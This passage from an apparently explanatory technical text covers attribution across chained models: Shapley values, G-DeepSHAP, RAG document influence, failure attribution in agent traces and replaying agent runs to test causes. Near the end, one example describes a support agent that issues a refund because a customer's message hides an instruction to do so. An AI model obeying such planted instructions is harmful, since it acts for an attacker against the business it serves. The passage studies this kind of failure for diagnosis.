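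The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages over all the orders. It gives the price (16 + 10)/2 = $13 and the volume (6 + 12)/2 = $9. For any input i, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and all the others have their values from a baseline, the case used for comparison. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the output when i joins S. The formula switches the inputs from baseline to actual one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in the output when i switches. The results for all inputs always add up to the difference between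 the actual output and the baseline output.

Now take an invented lender that approves anyone with a credit score of at least 600. The baseline applicant scores 620. The actual applicant has arrears, which cost her 40 points, and a higher income, which earns her 10, so she scores 590 and the lender refuses her. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the four combinations are:

| Applicant | Credit score | Decision |
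|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 620 | 1 |
| Baseline plus the arrears | 580 | 0 |
| Baseline plus the higher income | 630 | 1 |
| Actual applicant, with both | 590 | 0 |

The arrears change the decision from 1 to 0 whether we add them before or after the income, so their Shapley value is −1. The income never changes the decision, so its value is 0.

### Why correct explanations of each model do not add up

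Suppose the credit agency and the lender each explain only their own part. The agency reports that the arrears lowered the score by 40 points and the income raised it by 10. The lender reports that the score's fall from 620 to 590 accounts for the whole change in its decision. Both explanations are exactly right, but they aren't enough to explain the chain.

A second lender refuses nobody and offers €10 of credit for every point of the score, so its offer falls from €6,200 to €5,900. Its explanation matches the first lender's, because the score again accounts for the whole change. However, the arrears reduce this lender's offer by €400 and the income raises it by €100, which is 133% and −33% of the €300 drop. At the first lender, the figures are 100% and 0%. Since the separate explanations are the same in both cases, they aren't enough to work out which division is right. That also requires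 knowing how each lender treats scores of 580 and 630, which neither applicant had.

*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) describes the same gap inside a single medical model. One part calculates a risk factor from age and another from blood pressure. If these come to 2 and 3, the result could be 5 or 6, depending on whether the model adds or multiplies them. The paper therefore requires a separate explanation of how the parts combine. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) states that component explanations combine if each reproduces the mechanism of its component and the reader joins them according to the system's structure. "The lender approves scores of 600 or more" meets that condition, unlike "The score accounts for −1."

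Some systems make it easy to trace a decision back through several models. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) describes an intensive care system in which one model uses vital signs, another uses clinical notes, and a linear formula combines their results. A doctor can see how much each model contributed and which readings or phrases mattered within it. However, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, that explaining an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, can be infeasible even when every model has a small, fixed size.

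### Passing attributions back along the chain

Companies that can't or won't share their models need a method that works with separate explanations, even if it is only approximate. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, propose one called G-DeepSHAP, which starts at the final decision and works backwards:

1. Agree on a set of baseline cases with every company in the chain.
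2. Run the actual case and one baseline through the chain, and note each model's output for both.
3. Divide the change in the last model's output among its direct inputs, including any scores from earlier models.
4. Take the attribution of each earlier score and divide it by the change in that score.
5. Multiply the result by what each input contributed to the score.
6. Continue back to the original inputs, then repeat for the other baselines and average.

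In the credit example, step 3 gives the score an attribution of −1. The score changed by −30, so step 4 gives −1/−30, or one thirtieth of an approval per point. Step 5 then attributes −40/30 = −1.33 to the arrears and +10/30 = +0.33 to the income.

These numbers add up to −1, as the exact ones do, because the shortcut preserves the total at every model. But income now has a positive share in a decision that it never changed. The appendix to the 2021 preprint of *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* lists three requirements and only the Shapley value meets all three. One is that an input that makes no difference in any combination must get zero, and the shortcut violates it here. Dividing by the change in the score treats the lender's response as a straight line, so the shortcut gives the answer that would be correct for the lender that offers €10 per point. The preprint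 also proves that the shortcut is exact when every model in the chain is linear.

The +0.33 is meaningful, since the income did raise the score. An applicant who reads that her income "counted in her favour" learns something true about the agency's model. But she may wrongly conclude that it brought her closer to approval, when the lender would have refused her with or without it.

When different firms own the models, the lender explains its own decision and sends the agency the share attributed to the score. The agency divides that share among the score's inputs and sends the result back, without either firm revealing its model. Since the SCHUFA judgment, an agency whose score largely determines the decision may owe the applicant an explanation anyway, so it has a reason to cooperate.

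An exact answer may also need less sharing than it seems. If the lender uses only a cut-off, it can tell the agency that the cut-off is 600, and the agency can score all the combinations itself. With nine inputs there are 2⁹ = 512 combinations for each baseline, which is few enough for most scoring models. This gets harder when the lender's own model is complicated or its cut-off is secret.

### What the experiments tested

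Chen and colleagues tested the arrangement on applications for home equity loans. They divided 22 inputs among a simulated fraud model (three inputs), a credit model (nine) and a bank model, which used the remaining ten and both scores. They explained the results for 1,000 applicants using 100 baselines. When they explained the bank model alone, the fraud and credit scores ranked as extremely important, which is of little use to an applicant. Passing the attributions back through the earlier models revealed the inputs behind those scores, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account.

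One of these findings looks odd, because a low number of months since the last late payment counted in an applicant's favour. The data set probably uses a negative number for people who were never late, but without a note on the coding, an applicant who received this explanation would conclude that paying late recently had helped.

To check the attributions, the researchers replaced each applicant's five most important inputs with average values and measured whether the output moved as expected. G-DeepSHAP performed about as well as the best methods that calculate attributions for the whole pipeline at once, and it was several orders of magnitude faster. In a separate test on handwritten digits, where a neural network passed its results to a set of decision trees, G-DeepSHAP was about ten times faster than the alternatives.

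In a further experiment, the researchers treated a model's error as the last model in the chain. They trained a model to predict deaths from health surveys, then changed body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data. Attributions for the predictions barely revealed the change. Attributions for the error revealed it, but only among people who had died. Explaining the error may therefore be more useful than explaining the decision to a developer looking for faulty data.

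The loan experiment is good evidence that the method can find important inputs quickly, but weaker evidence that it divides responsibility correctly. In the credit example, the exact values and the shortcut both rank arrears as the most harmful input, so both would give the same result when it is removed first. The companies were also imaginary. According to the preprint, all three models, including the "fraud" model, learned to predict loan risk. No original input went to more than one model, whereas a real agency and lender might both use income.

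Chen and colleagues suggest using G-DeepSHAP for debugging or for finding patterns to investigate further. For high-stakes decisions, they prefer a method with mathematical guarantees or a model simple enough to understand directly. They add that neither is feasible in many chains of models with separate owners, the situation they designed G-DeepSHAP for.

### Other ways to divide responsibility

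Passing attributions back can make a helpful input look harmful. *Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) studies classifiers that use each other's predictions. In one example, a model predicts obesity, and the next model uses that prediction to predict psoriasis. A direct explanation of the psoriasis model may give exercise and diet no share, because the obesity prediction already carries their influence. To recover that influence, the method divides the obesity prediction's share among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions, regardless of whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

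Absolute sizes ignore direction. In the credit example, 40 and 10 become 80% and 20% of the blame:

| Method | Arrears | Higher income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values for the chain | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Chen and colleagues | −1.33 | +0.33 | −1 |
| Ayad and colleagues, absolute sizes | −0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |

The parts can be wrong even when the total is correct. In the last row, earning more appears to have hurt the applicant. Ayad and colleagues say that an analyst can keep the signs instead, which would turn the last row into the one above it.

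Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *Decision-Value Attribution in Predict-then-Optimize Systems*, treat the prediction and the decision rule as one system instead of passing anything back between them. They calculate Shapley values for what the decision is worth, for example in money. An input can change the forecast a lot without changing the decision, while a small change in the forecast near a decision boundary can change the decision completely. In case studies on electricity storage and ambulance coverage, they found that an input's importance to the forecast can be a poor guide to its importance to the decision.

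The method can value a decision using either the model's forecast or the real outcome. A lender could ask which inputs made a refusal look profitable, and later which ones made it a mistake. But someone has to run the entire pipeline on combinations of inputs, so the method doesn't suit companies that keep their models separate.

Sometimes people need to know which model was wrong rather than which input mattered. Mei and Lin divide the error in a bank's loss forecast among three models, which predict early repayment, default, and the share of a loan that the bank loses after a default. They replace the models' predictions with actual outcomes in all 2³ = 8 combinations, which typically takes only a few seconds. This works only where an actual outcome exists. If a borrower never defaulted, nobody knows what share the bank would have lost, so Mei and Lin keep the third model's prediction and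 attribute none of the error on that loan to that model.

### Thresholds, baselines and inputs that move together

The shortcut becomes unstable when inputs nearly cancel out. Suppose the baseline applicant scores 600, the arrears subtract 40 points and the income adds 39. The actual score is 599, so the lender refuses. The shortcut divides by the change in the score, which is −1, and gives the arrears −40 and the income +39, although the decision only moved from 1 to 0. The exact values are still −1 for the arrears and 0 for the income. In an average over 100 baselines, this one comparison would contribute −0.4 to the arrears' value.

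If the income had added 40 points, it would have offset the arrears and left the score unchanged, and the method would have assigned zero to both inputs to avoid dividing by zero. With a baseline of 620, the exact values are −0.5 for the arrears and +0.5 for the income, because the income prevents the rejection that the arrears alone would have caused. For a lender with a single cut-off, it is often better to explain the score and state the cut-off: "You were ten points short. The arrears lowered your score by 40 points, and your income raised it by 10."

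That sentence and all the numbers so far still depend on the baseline, which is the numerical version of the foil, the alternative that the person asking had in mind. Suppose a second approved applicant has no arrears and an even higher income, worth 30 points instead of 10, and scores 650. Compared with her, the refused applicant has two disadvantages, but neither would have led to refusal on its own, since the arrears alone give 610 and the lower income alone gives 630. The exact values for arrears and income are now −0.5 each. Nothing about the refused applicant has changed, but income now accounts for half the refusal, compared with none of it in the first comparison.

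Chen and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over many baselines, which here gives −0.75 for the arrears and −0.25 for the income. Averaging the two baseline applicants into one person with a score of 635 would instead give −1 and 0. In their tests, about 1,000 baselines were enough for consistent results. The attributions also depend on which people are used as baselines. When they explained a 74-year-old man's predicted risk of death against the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal. When they compared him with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that although the Shapley value is the only method with certain mathematical properties, the many ways of applying it to a model give different answers. A company should therefore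 report the baseline with the numbers.

Related inputs cause trouble because the calculation mixes two people's data. The credit model in the loan experiment used both an applicant's worst late payment ever and the time since her most recent one. Combining a person who always paid on time with one who didn't can produce someone who has never paid late but whose most recent late payment was three months ago. The model's score for this impossible person then affects the result. An alternative is to fill in the missing values from people who resemble the applicant, but then an input the model never uses can get a share because it is correlated with one the model does use.

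The right division also depends on what causes what. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The model receives the season and the rain as inputs but directly uses only whether the sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet. If the calculation changes each input independently, the season receives no attribution, although a change of season would affect the sprinkler and the rain. Another method assigns all the attribution to the season. The paper's method instead assigns attributions to the links between causes and effects, which shows both direct and indirect influence. In the credit example, a fall in income might have caused the arrears. The method could represent this, but it needs a correct causal diagram, which few lenders will have.

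### Retrieved documents, free text and loops

Passing attributions back requires a number at every hand-off. In the refund run, step 2 passed step 3 a policy document, and the method cannot divide by the difference between the phrases "full refund" and "20% refund".

An investigator can still explain the search and the language model separately, but the two explanations may concern different documents. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, measured how often this happens. They gave language models ten retrieved documents per question and estimated each document's influence on the answer (its Shapley value) by leaving some of the documents out. Depending on the models and the set of questions, the language model largely ignored the top-ranked document in 16.0% to 77.5% of cases. In 15.0% to 83.0%, the most influential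 document was one the search had ranked well below the top. An explanation of why the search ranked a document first would therefore often concern a document that hardly affected the answer.

The language models had only 7 to 12 billion parameters and the documents averaged only 50 to 90 words, so the percentages may be different for current systems. Ignoring the top document isn't always a fault, since several documents may contain the same answer. To get numbers from text, Randl and colleagues kept the words of the original answer fixed and measured how the model's prediction of each word changed as they removed documents. This shows which documents supported the model's answer, but not what the model would have written without them, which is what the clerk with the €200 refund wants to know.

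Some pipelines also choose which model runs next. An attribution that assumes a fixed chain can miss a choice of model that affected the decision. *SETA* (2026), a method for finding faults in systems with several AI components, therefore records which components ran for each input, which ones should have run, and how their outputs changed when the input did.

Loops remove the starting point that the backward calculation needs. Suppose each refusal goes on the applicant's credit record and lowers her next score. The decision is then both a result of the score and a cause of it. An analyst who knows how many rounds there were can break the loop by treating the March score, the March refusal and the June score as separate items. Changing one of an agent's inputs, however, may change the number of rounds and the tools the agent uses, so the original and changed runs may not have matching steps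 to compare. Chaduvula and colleagues accept that attributions for single steps can be informative, but only if they can be combined into an account of the whole run.

### When a counterfactual serves the applicant better

The refused applicant can use a counterfactual such as "Without the arrears, we would have approved you" without knowing what a baseline is. She can check the arrears, dispute them if they aren't real, or wait until they no longer count. She couldn't learn from an attribution of −1 how much has to change.

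The attribution of 0 for income could even mislead her into thinking that a higher income wouldn't help. It means only that the difference between her income and the baseline applicant's did not affect the decision. She is ten points short, so a rise in income that earned her ten more would get her approved with the arrears still on her record. If a company sent her only the Shapley values, she would not see this option, but a second counterfactual would show it.

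Counterfactuals work best for a yes-or-no decision that one or two realistic changes would reverse. If twenty small disadvantages together led to a refusal, naming any single change that would have reversed it is somewhat arbitrary, and a ranked list of the disadvantages may be more accurate. A lender looking for patterns across thousands of refusals also needs explanations it can aggregate. Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say a causal diagram can be used to answer a specific question with a specific counterfactual, but summarising many counterfactuals into a picture of the whole model is much harder, and they use attributions for that.

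The lender should run the changed case through both models before it sends the sentence. If the applicant clears her arrears with a new loan, the agency's model may take off points for the new debt, but the score of 630 was for someone with no arrears and no such loan. The sentence also needs a date, because the lender may raise its cut-off before she applies again.

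## Finding the responsible step by reading the trace

A lender can run a changed application through two scoring models in seconds. But an agent's failed run may have a hundred steps, and a developer must first choose which one to change, usually by reading the trace or having a language model read it.

Researchers use the term failure attribution for naming the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. They measure step accuracy, the share of failed runs in which a reader names the exact step that annotators labelled, and agent accuracy, which only requires the right agent. Suppose one model carried out steps 1, 3 and 5 of the refund run, and annotators labelled step 3. A reader who blames the confirmation email at step 5 gets the agent right but the step wrong. When one agent takes most of the steps, a developer who knows only which agent was responsible still has most of the trace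 to search.

### Which step is decisive?

The labels depend on what counts as the decisive step. Researchers use three main definitions, and each one picks a different step of the refund run:

| Definition | Step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest error that caused the failure | 2 | With the 2026 policy, step 3 would probably have decided on €40 |
| Point where failure became unavoidable | 4 | Until the money left, the shop could still have corrected the amount |
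| Missed chance to recover | 3 | The model received a policy marked "2025" and didn't question it |

The Who&When benchmark and Wang and colleagues' *TrajAudit* both use the first definition. Z(τ) is 1 if run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Step t is decisive if some replacement for it, with all earlier steps unchanged, leads to a successful run τ′, so that Z(τ′) = 0. The label goes to the earliest decisive step.

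Taken literally, "some replacement" is too broad. If step 1 had written "Late delivery, refund 20%" instead of "Late delivery", step 3 might have paid €40. Under the definition, step 1 would then be responsible, even though it classified the complaint correctly. Annotators therefore have to limit the replacements to what each step was supposed to do. The guideline in *TrajAudit* adds that a step counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a wrong direction, not while it is still considering several.

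The second definition, which Chen and colleagues use, becomes more useful as agents improve. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) points out that capable agents may repair their early errors, which then don't contribute to the final failure. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), a study of robots, checks for such repairs by looking at the robot's first three attempts to replan after each suspected error.

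The third definition often identifies several steps. In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), annotators looked for agents that kept sending the same query after getting the same unsuccessful result. They marked every repeat as contributing to the failure, but didn't blame the first attempt for the repetition.

Each definition also suggests a different repair. The shop could filter out expired policies at step 2, tell step 3 to check dates, or add a check before step 4. If a developer asks which step was responsible without specifying a definition, the answer may be correct under a definition she didn't intend.

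### Three ways to read

Who&When compares three procedures for a language model that reads a trace:

1. **Whole trace at once.** The model receives the complete trace and names an agent and a step.
2. **Step by step.** The model sees the run up to step 1, then up to step 2, and so on. Each time it decides whether the latest step is the decisive error, and the search stops at the first "yes".
3. **Binary search.** The model decides which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step remains.

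For a trace of 128 steps, the first procedure takes one call to the model, the second takes up to 128, and the third, a binary search, takes seven. With the first, a very long trace may not fit into the model's input. The second avoids this problem early in the trace, but one false alarm ends the search at the wrong step. If the model wrongly flags 5% of sound steps and the decisive step is the 20th, the search reaches it only 0.95¹⁹ = 38% of the time. In the binary search, one wrong choice permanently excludes the decisive step. If each choice is right 90% of the time, all seven are right only 0.9⁷ = 48% of the time.

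Someone who reads the trace step by step also doesn't see how the run ends. At step 2 of the refund run, she sees a search that returned a genuine policy, and she has little reason to stop there unless she already knows that the right refund was €40.

The software that processes the reader's replies can fail as well. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, ran Who&When's code with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. On short traces, the step-by-step procedure found the right step 4.0% of the time, compared with the 25.5% that Who&When reports. The program registered an error only if the reply began with a fixed phrase. The small model often answered in another format, and the program counted those replies as "no error". Anyone who automates trace reading should count the replies that the program couldn't interpret.

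### From 14% to about half

Who&When started this line of research in May 2025 with failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Reading the whole trace at once was the best way to identify the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, while reading step by step was the best way to identify the responsible step, with 14.2% accuracy. Both figures are averages over short and long traces, and over readers with and without the correct answer to the task.

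Models have improved a great deal since then. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer ones on the same benchmark. The best step accuracy was 52% on short traces, which average 9 steps, and 39% on long ones, which average 29:

| Model | Short: agent | Short: step | Long: agent | Long: step |
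|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The ranking of these models means little. The unrounded percentages fit test sets of only 63 short and 28 long traces, so Opus 4.8 leads Opus 5 on long traces by a single trace (11 against 10). With 28 traces, a score of 39% is compatible with a true accuracy from about 24% to 58%.

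Zheng and colleagues mainly wanted to know why small models do so badly at finding the responsible step. They tested seven models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. With the best of three prompting methods, the models found the right step in only 11% to 24% of short traces. They might be unable to recognise the failing step, or they might recognise it but name another.

The researchers used linear probes to look for the responsible step. As a model reads a trace, it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A probe takes the activations at the last word of each step, multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. The researchers chose the weights using traces where the responsible step was already known, without changing the language model. They then had the probe pick the highest-scoring step in new traces.

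The probes beat the best prompt for every model, with step accuracies of 37% to 48% on short traces and 18% to 29% on long ones. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on short traces rose from 14% with prompting to 48% with the probe, close to that of the best large models. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The name is slightly too strong, because only the probe had seen labelled examples, and some of the difference may come from it learning the annotators' habits.

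A second experiment gives better evidence that the models can use this information. Attention heads are small components that control which earlier text a model draws on. Zheng and colleagues looked for heads that concentrated on the failing step and for others that strongly influenced the answer. They then used a vote among the first group to select a step and added a signal for that step to the second group. This "grafting" raised step accuracy above the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of traces, though it lowered agent accuracy in three of the fourteen cases. For Qwen2.5-7B on short traces, step accuracy rose from 14% to 30%. The method needed labelled traces only to choose the heads.

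Both methods need access to a model's internals, so a company that rents a closed model can't use them. They are more relevant to companies that run an open model themselves, perhaps because they don't want to send traces containing customer data elsewhere.

### When the agent simply stops

Many failed runs contain no wrong action. Naagarajan and Streif studied silent failures, in which an agent misses its goal without a crash or an error message. They used τ-bench, a simulation in which agents serve airline and retail customers and the final state of a database shows whether the agent did its job. In one run, the agent took four steps, none of which made it impossible to change the customer's reservation: it considered the request, looked up the customer, thought again and passed the case to a human without making the change.

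They call this an omission. A harmful action, by contrast, puts the goal out of reach, as when an agent cancels a booking that it can't restore. To tell the two apart, they replayed each failed run from a fresh database and checked after every step whether the correct actions could still produce the right final state. If a step changed the answer from yes to no, it was the decisive one.

Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had such a step. The share was 36% for airline customers and 2% for retail customers. For the other 530, Naagarajan and Streif had to choose the step by convention. They labeled the point where the agent gave up, meaning the hand-off to a human or the last use of a tool. By definition, this is at or near the end of the run.

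A rule that always names the last step can do well without reading the trace. It was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time on three sets of runs by Llama models, but only 15% and 41% of the time on runs by two other agents. On 38 failures where replay had confirmed the decisive step, the best rule based only on a step's position scored 44%, about the same as random guessing at 43%. Random guessing scored that high because many of these runs are very short.

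GPT-4o did worse than the last-step rule on all three Llama sets, partly because it applied a different definition of the responsible step. In the 32 longer runs from one set, it named one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the late label only 6 times. Much of another model's apparent inability to read traces also came from a difference in definition. When the researchers told Mistral-Small-24B that the decisive step of an omission is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another, still below the last-step rule.

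In a newer simulation of telecom customer service, 87% of 199 failures by GPT-4.1 had a step after which the goal could no longer be reached, so the 11% figure doesn't apply to agents in general. That figure is also compatible with the result in *TrajAudit*, where correcting the labelled step rescued all 30 runs tested. If an agent gives up while success is still possible, replacing that step with a better one may well make the run succeed. Such a run would have a decisive step under the first definition but not under the second.

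People have to notice a silent failure before they can attribute it. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares an agent's activations just before each action with the average from successful runs, and scores the run by its most unusual step. Given one failed and one successful run, the detector ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time (chance is 50%). The figure was 64% for a detector based on transcript length and 55% for one that compared the text with that of successful runs.

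A language model that judged the transcripts did no better than chance, at 43%, and called 99% of the runs failures. It couldn't see the final database, and a successful run can end in the same polite hand-off as a failed one. The activation detector's score fell to 62% when a failed run contained no tool error. Even with two extra signals, only a quarter of the runs it flagged would be actual failures if 5% of runs failed and it flagged 10% of the successful ones. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector to decide which runs people should review first.

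### Positional lift

A step accuracy of 70% sounds good until one knows that "always the last step" would have scored 67%. Naagarajan and Streif propose reporting the difference, which they call positional lift:

L = Acc(f) − A_pos

L = Acc(f) − A_pos, where Acc(f) is the step accuracy of method f and A_pos is the accuracy of the best rule that uses only a step's position. Here L = 70 − 67 = 3 percentage points. The 67% was measured on a set of 39 failures, so 3 points is about one run.

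To calculate A_pos, a researcher needs only the length of each run and the position of its label:

1. Score three rules on the labels: always the first step, always the middle one and always the last.
2. Pick the best rule on a random half of the runs, measure it on the other half, and average over many such splits.
3. Subtract the result from the method's accuracy, and test whether the difference could be due to chance.
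4. If there are several methods or sets of runs, make the test stricter to allow for the number of comparisons.

Naagarajan and Streif applied a similar correction to ten published results on Who&When, and six still beat the positional rule. RAFFLES was the best system on short traces, followed by AgenTracer-8B, and CHIEF was the best on long traces. AgenTracer-8B is a small model that, according to *AgenTracer*, was trained on failures created through replay and deliberate faults.

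| System | Traces | Step accuracy | Positional rule | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Short | 51.6% | 15.9% (first step) | 35.7 |
| AgenTracer-8B | Short | 42.9% | 15.9% (first step) | 27.0 |
| CHIEF | Long | 29.3% | 12.1% (last step) | 17.2 |
| Who&When's best | Short | 25.4% | 15.9% (first step) | 9.5 (could be chance) |

On long traces, the best result in Who&When was 8.6%, lower than the last-step rule's, so the first readers hadn't shown that they could find information in the trace beyond what a step's position provides. Some later readers do find such information.

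Lift depends on which rules the researcher thought to compare against. On the short traces, always naming the second step is right 26% of the time, which beats all three standard rules and Who&When's best result, though the leading systems do much better. Zheng and colleagues don't compare their results with a positional rule, but their 52% on short traces would be a lift of about 26 points over this one. On long traces, the best fixed choice is the ninth step, which is right 13% of the time, so their 39% would also be a lift of about 26 points. These figures are rough because Zheng and colleagues tested only some of the traces. By the same measure, the probes on small models gain about 11 to 22 points on short traces, so position alone probably can't explain their success.

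A method can have a negative lift even if it uses the content. GPT-4o read the airline runs but scored lower than the last-step rule because the labels followed a convention it hadn't been given.

### When several steps share the blame

All these scores rely on each failure having one correct answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that a failure often has several. Suppose a team of agents searches the web for a result that it could have calculated with code. An expert who considers either approach acceptable may blame a later mistake in the search, while one who expected code will blame the decision to search.

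Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that anyone marked, all three experts marked 16%, two marked 28%, and only one marked 56%. The reading was slow, taking each expert about 31 minutes for the longer runs, which averaged 33 steps.

According to Wang and colleagues, the 2025 benchmark TRAIL has 148 traces, labeled with all plausible errors rather than a single responsible step. The errors fall into 20 categories, such as formatting mistakes and ignored instructions. Naagarajan and Streif examined 143 of these traces and found more than one error in 81% of them, with an average of four. When they counted only one step per trace as correct, GPT-4o never identified that step exactly, but came within two steps of it 18% of the time.

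Some of the disagreement between experts comes from the instructions. In and colleagues deliberately gave their experts no guidance on what a correct run should look like and let them mark as many steps as they wanted. In *TrajAudit*, two annotators worked from a shared guideline and reached a kappa of 0.78 (1 is perfect), but on 102 unusually clear runs that the researchers had kept from an original 500. Agreement was higher still, at 0.929, in *Verifying the Verifiers*, where annotators only had to decide whether the agent or a defective task caused a failure.

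Language models also disagree. *ReCast* (2026) used three models to label the responsible step in 1,496 failed runs. All the valid answers matched in 766 runs, and two of the three models agreed in another 346. The remaining 384 went to people for review. Agreement among models is a convenient way to produce labels, but it doesn't show that the labels are right, since all three models could be biased towards early steps.

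An experimenter can avoid the dispute by causing the failure herself. *Who&When Pro* replays the start of a successful run exactly, then injects an error, so the point where the failure began is known. Its 12,326 such failures are good for checking whether a reader can find a planted error, but in a live pipeline two small weaknesses may together cause a failure that neither would have caused alone.

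In and colleagues preserve the experts' disagreement by ranking steps according to how many experts marked them. A model gets credit for putting the same steps near the top. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the shorter runs, compared with 0.31 for random choice, and 0.44 on the longer ones, compared with 0.13. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underestimated models.

That is probably true in part, since naming a step that two of three experts would blame is still of some use. But a ranking score isn't comparable with step accuracy, and In and colleagues compare their models with random choice rather than a positional rule. The score of 0.44 also shows that long traces remain difficult even when several answers count as correct.

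In the refund run, an expert who blames step 2 and one who blames step 3 could both be right. The shop can repair both steps and doesn't need to decide which one to call the cause, unless that determines who pays for the mistake.

### Reading for hypotheses

Models name the right step around 40% to 50% of the time, so a developer should test the step a model names before relying on it. Testing that step first can save her a lot of work. In a 29-step trace, she would otherwise have 29 steps to test, and a model like Opus 4.8 would name the right one first about two times in five.

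She will get better suggestions if she gives the reader the full inputs, the result she expected and her definition of the decisive step. She should also ask for several candidates, each with a passage from the trace that supports it and a description of what the step should have done instead. She can later use that description to decide what to change in a re-run.

It also helps to ask different models. A study by In and colleagues compared three answers from a single model with one answer from each of three models. On shorter runs, the best single model scored 0.79 and the best mixture 0.82. On longer runs, the scores were 0.44 and 0.50. Models from different companies disagreed more than repeated answers from the same model did, so they added more candidates worth considering.

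Reading the trace can be enough on its own when the repair is easy and makes sense whatever the cause. The shop should stop its search from returning expired policies even if the old policy turns out not to explain this €200. It needs stronger evidence before it charges a supplier for the loss, rewrites step 3 or tells the customer why she was overpaid. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states in its title that someone has to run the alternative. Methods such as DoVer and ReplayRCA do this by making a change based on the suspected cause and re-running the agent. For the refund, the clerk suspects the old policy from step 2 and the line about generosity in step 3's instructions, and she can test both by running step 3 again.

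## Testing a suspected cause by re-running the steps

An investigator can test a suspected cause by replaying part of the run. She restores the state before the suspected step, changes one thing and lets the pipeline continue. She also replays from the same state without the change and compares the outcomes. Because a language model can give different answers to the same input, she repeats both versions several times.

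For the refund, the experiment can stop at step 3, since the clerk only needs to see what the model decides. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses the same shortcut to find faults in what an agent keeps in its context. It holds everything before a decision fixed, edits the model's input at that point, and samples only that decision. This takes less compute than running the whole task again, and later steps can't diverge for unrelated reasons.

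Suppose the clerk runs step 3 twenty times with each of these inputs:

| Input to step 3 | Runs that decided on €200 |
|---|---|
| 2025 policy, with the line about generosity (the original input) | 20 of 20 |
| 2026 policy, with the line | 3 of 20 |
| 2025 policy, without the line | 20 of 20 |
| 2026 policy, without the line | 0 of 20 |

The runs with the original input are the control. If only a few of them had led to €200, either the payment was partly bad luck or the clerk had restored the input incorrectly. Changing only the policy cut the share of €200 decisions from 100% to 15%, so the old policy caused the overpayment, in the sense that it made a full refund much more likely.

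The effect of the line about generosity is harder to judge. With the 2026 policy, three of 20 runs gave a full refund when the line was included, and none did when it was left out. This difference could be chance (p is about 0.23), and the true rate with the line could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The shop can remove the old policy now, but it should run more tests before deciding whether to keep the line.

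The two policies differ in more than the percentage, so to test whether the date affects the model's decision, an engineer can run step 3 with the 2025 text and change only the year. If the result is still €200, the model will probably follow the next outdated document too.

### Five ways to change a run

In a longer run, the steps after the change have to run again as well. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents open-source software for this. The main example is a support agent that issues a refund because a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to do so. Like Chaduvula and colleagues, Shah represents a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations. To turn this into a causal model, Shah treats each action as a random draw that depends on the state, and adds an outcome, a score from 0 to 1 that the user defines. The software can make five kinds of change at a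 step:

| Intervention | What changes | Example in the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | The agent draws its action again from the same state | Run step 3 again with the same input |
| do_action | The investigator forces a particular action | Make step 3 decide on €40 |
| do_observation | A different tool result replaces the original | Return the 2026 policy at step 2 |
| do_context | The investigator edits the history | Delete the line about generosity |
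| do_policy | Another model takes over from this step | Use a different model from step 3 onwards |

In do_policy, "policy" means the model's way of choosing actions, not a refund policy. After any of these changes, the agent makes all its later decisions again. Running several continuations gives a distribution of outcomes, which the software reports with confidence intervals.

Shah uses do_resample to look for the responsible step. The software keeps the actions before a step, has the agent sample that step again, and measures how much less often the run ends badly. However, the agent also samples every later step again. Suppose step 1 of a three-step run has no influence on the outcome, at step 2 the agent chooses wrongly 40% of the time, and at step 3 it carries out that choice. In the recorded run, the agent chose wrongly. Resampling step 1 also resamples step 2, so the probability of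 failure falls from 1 to 0.4. Step 1 therefore seems to have an effect of 0.6, the same as step 2.

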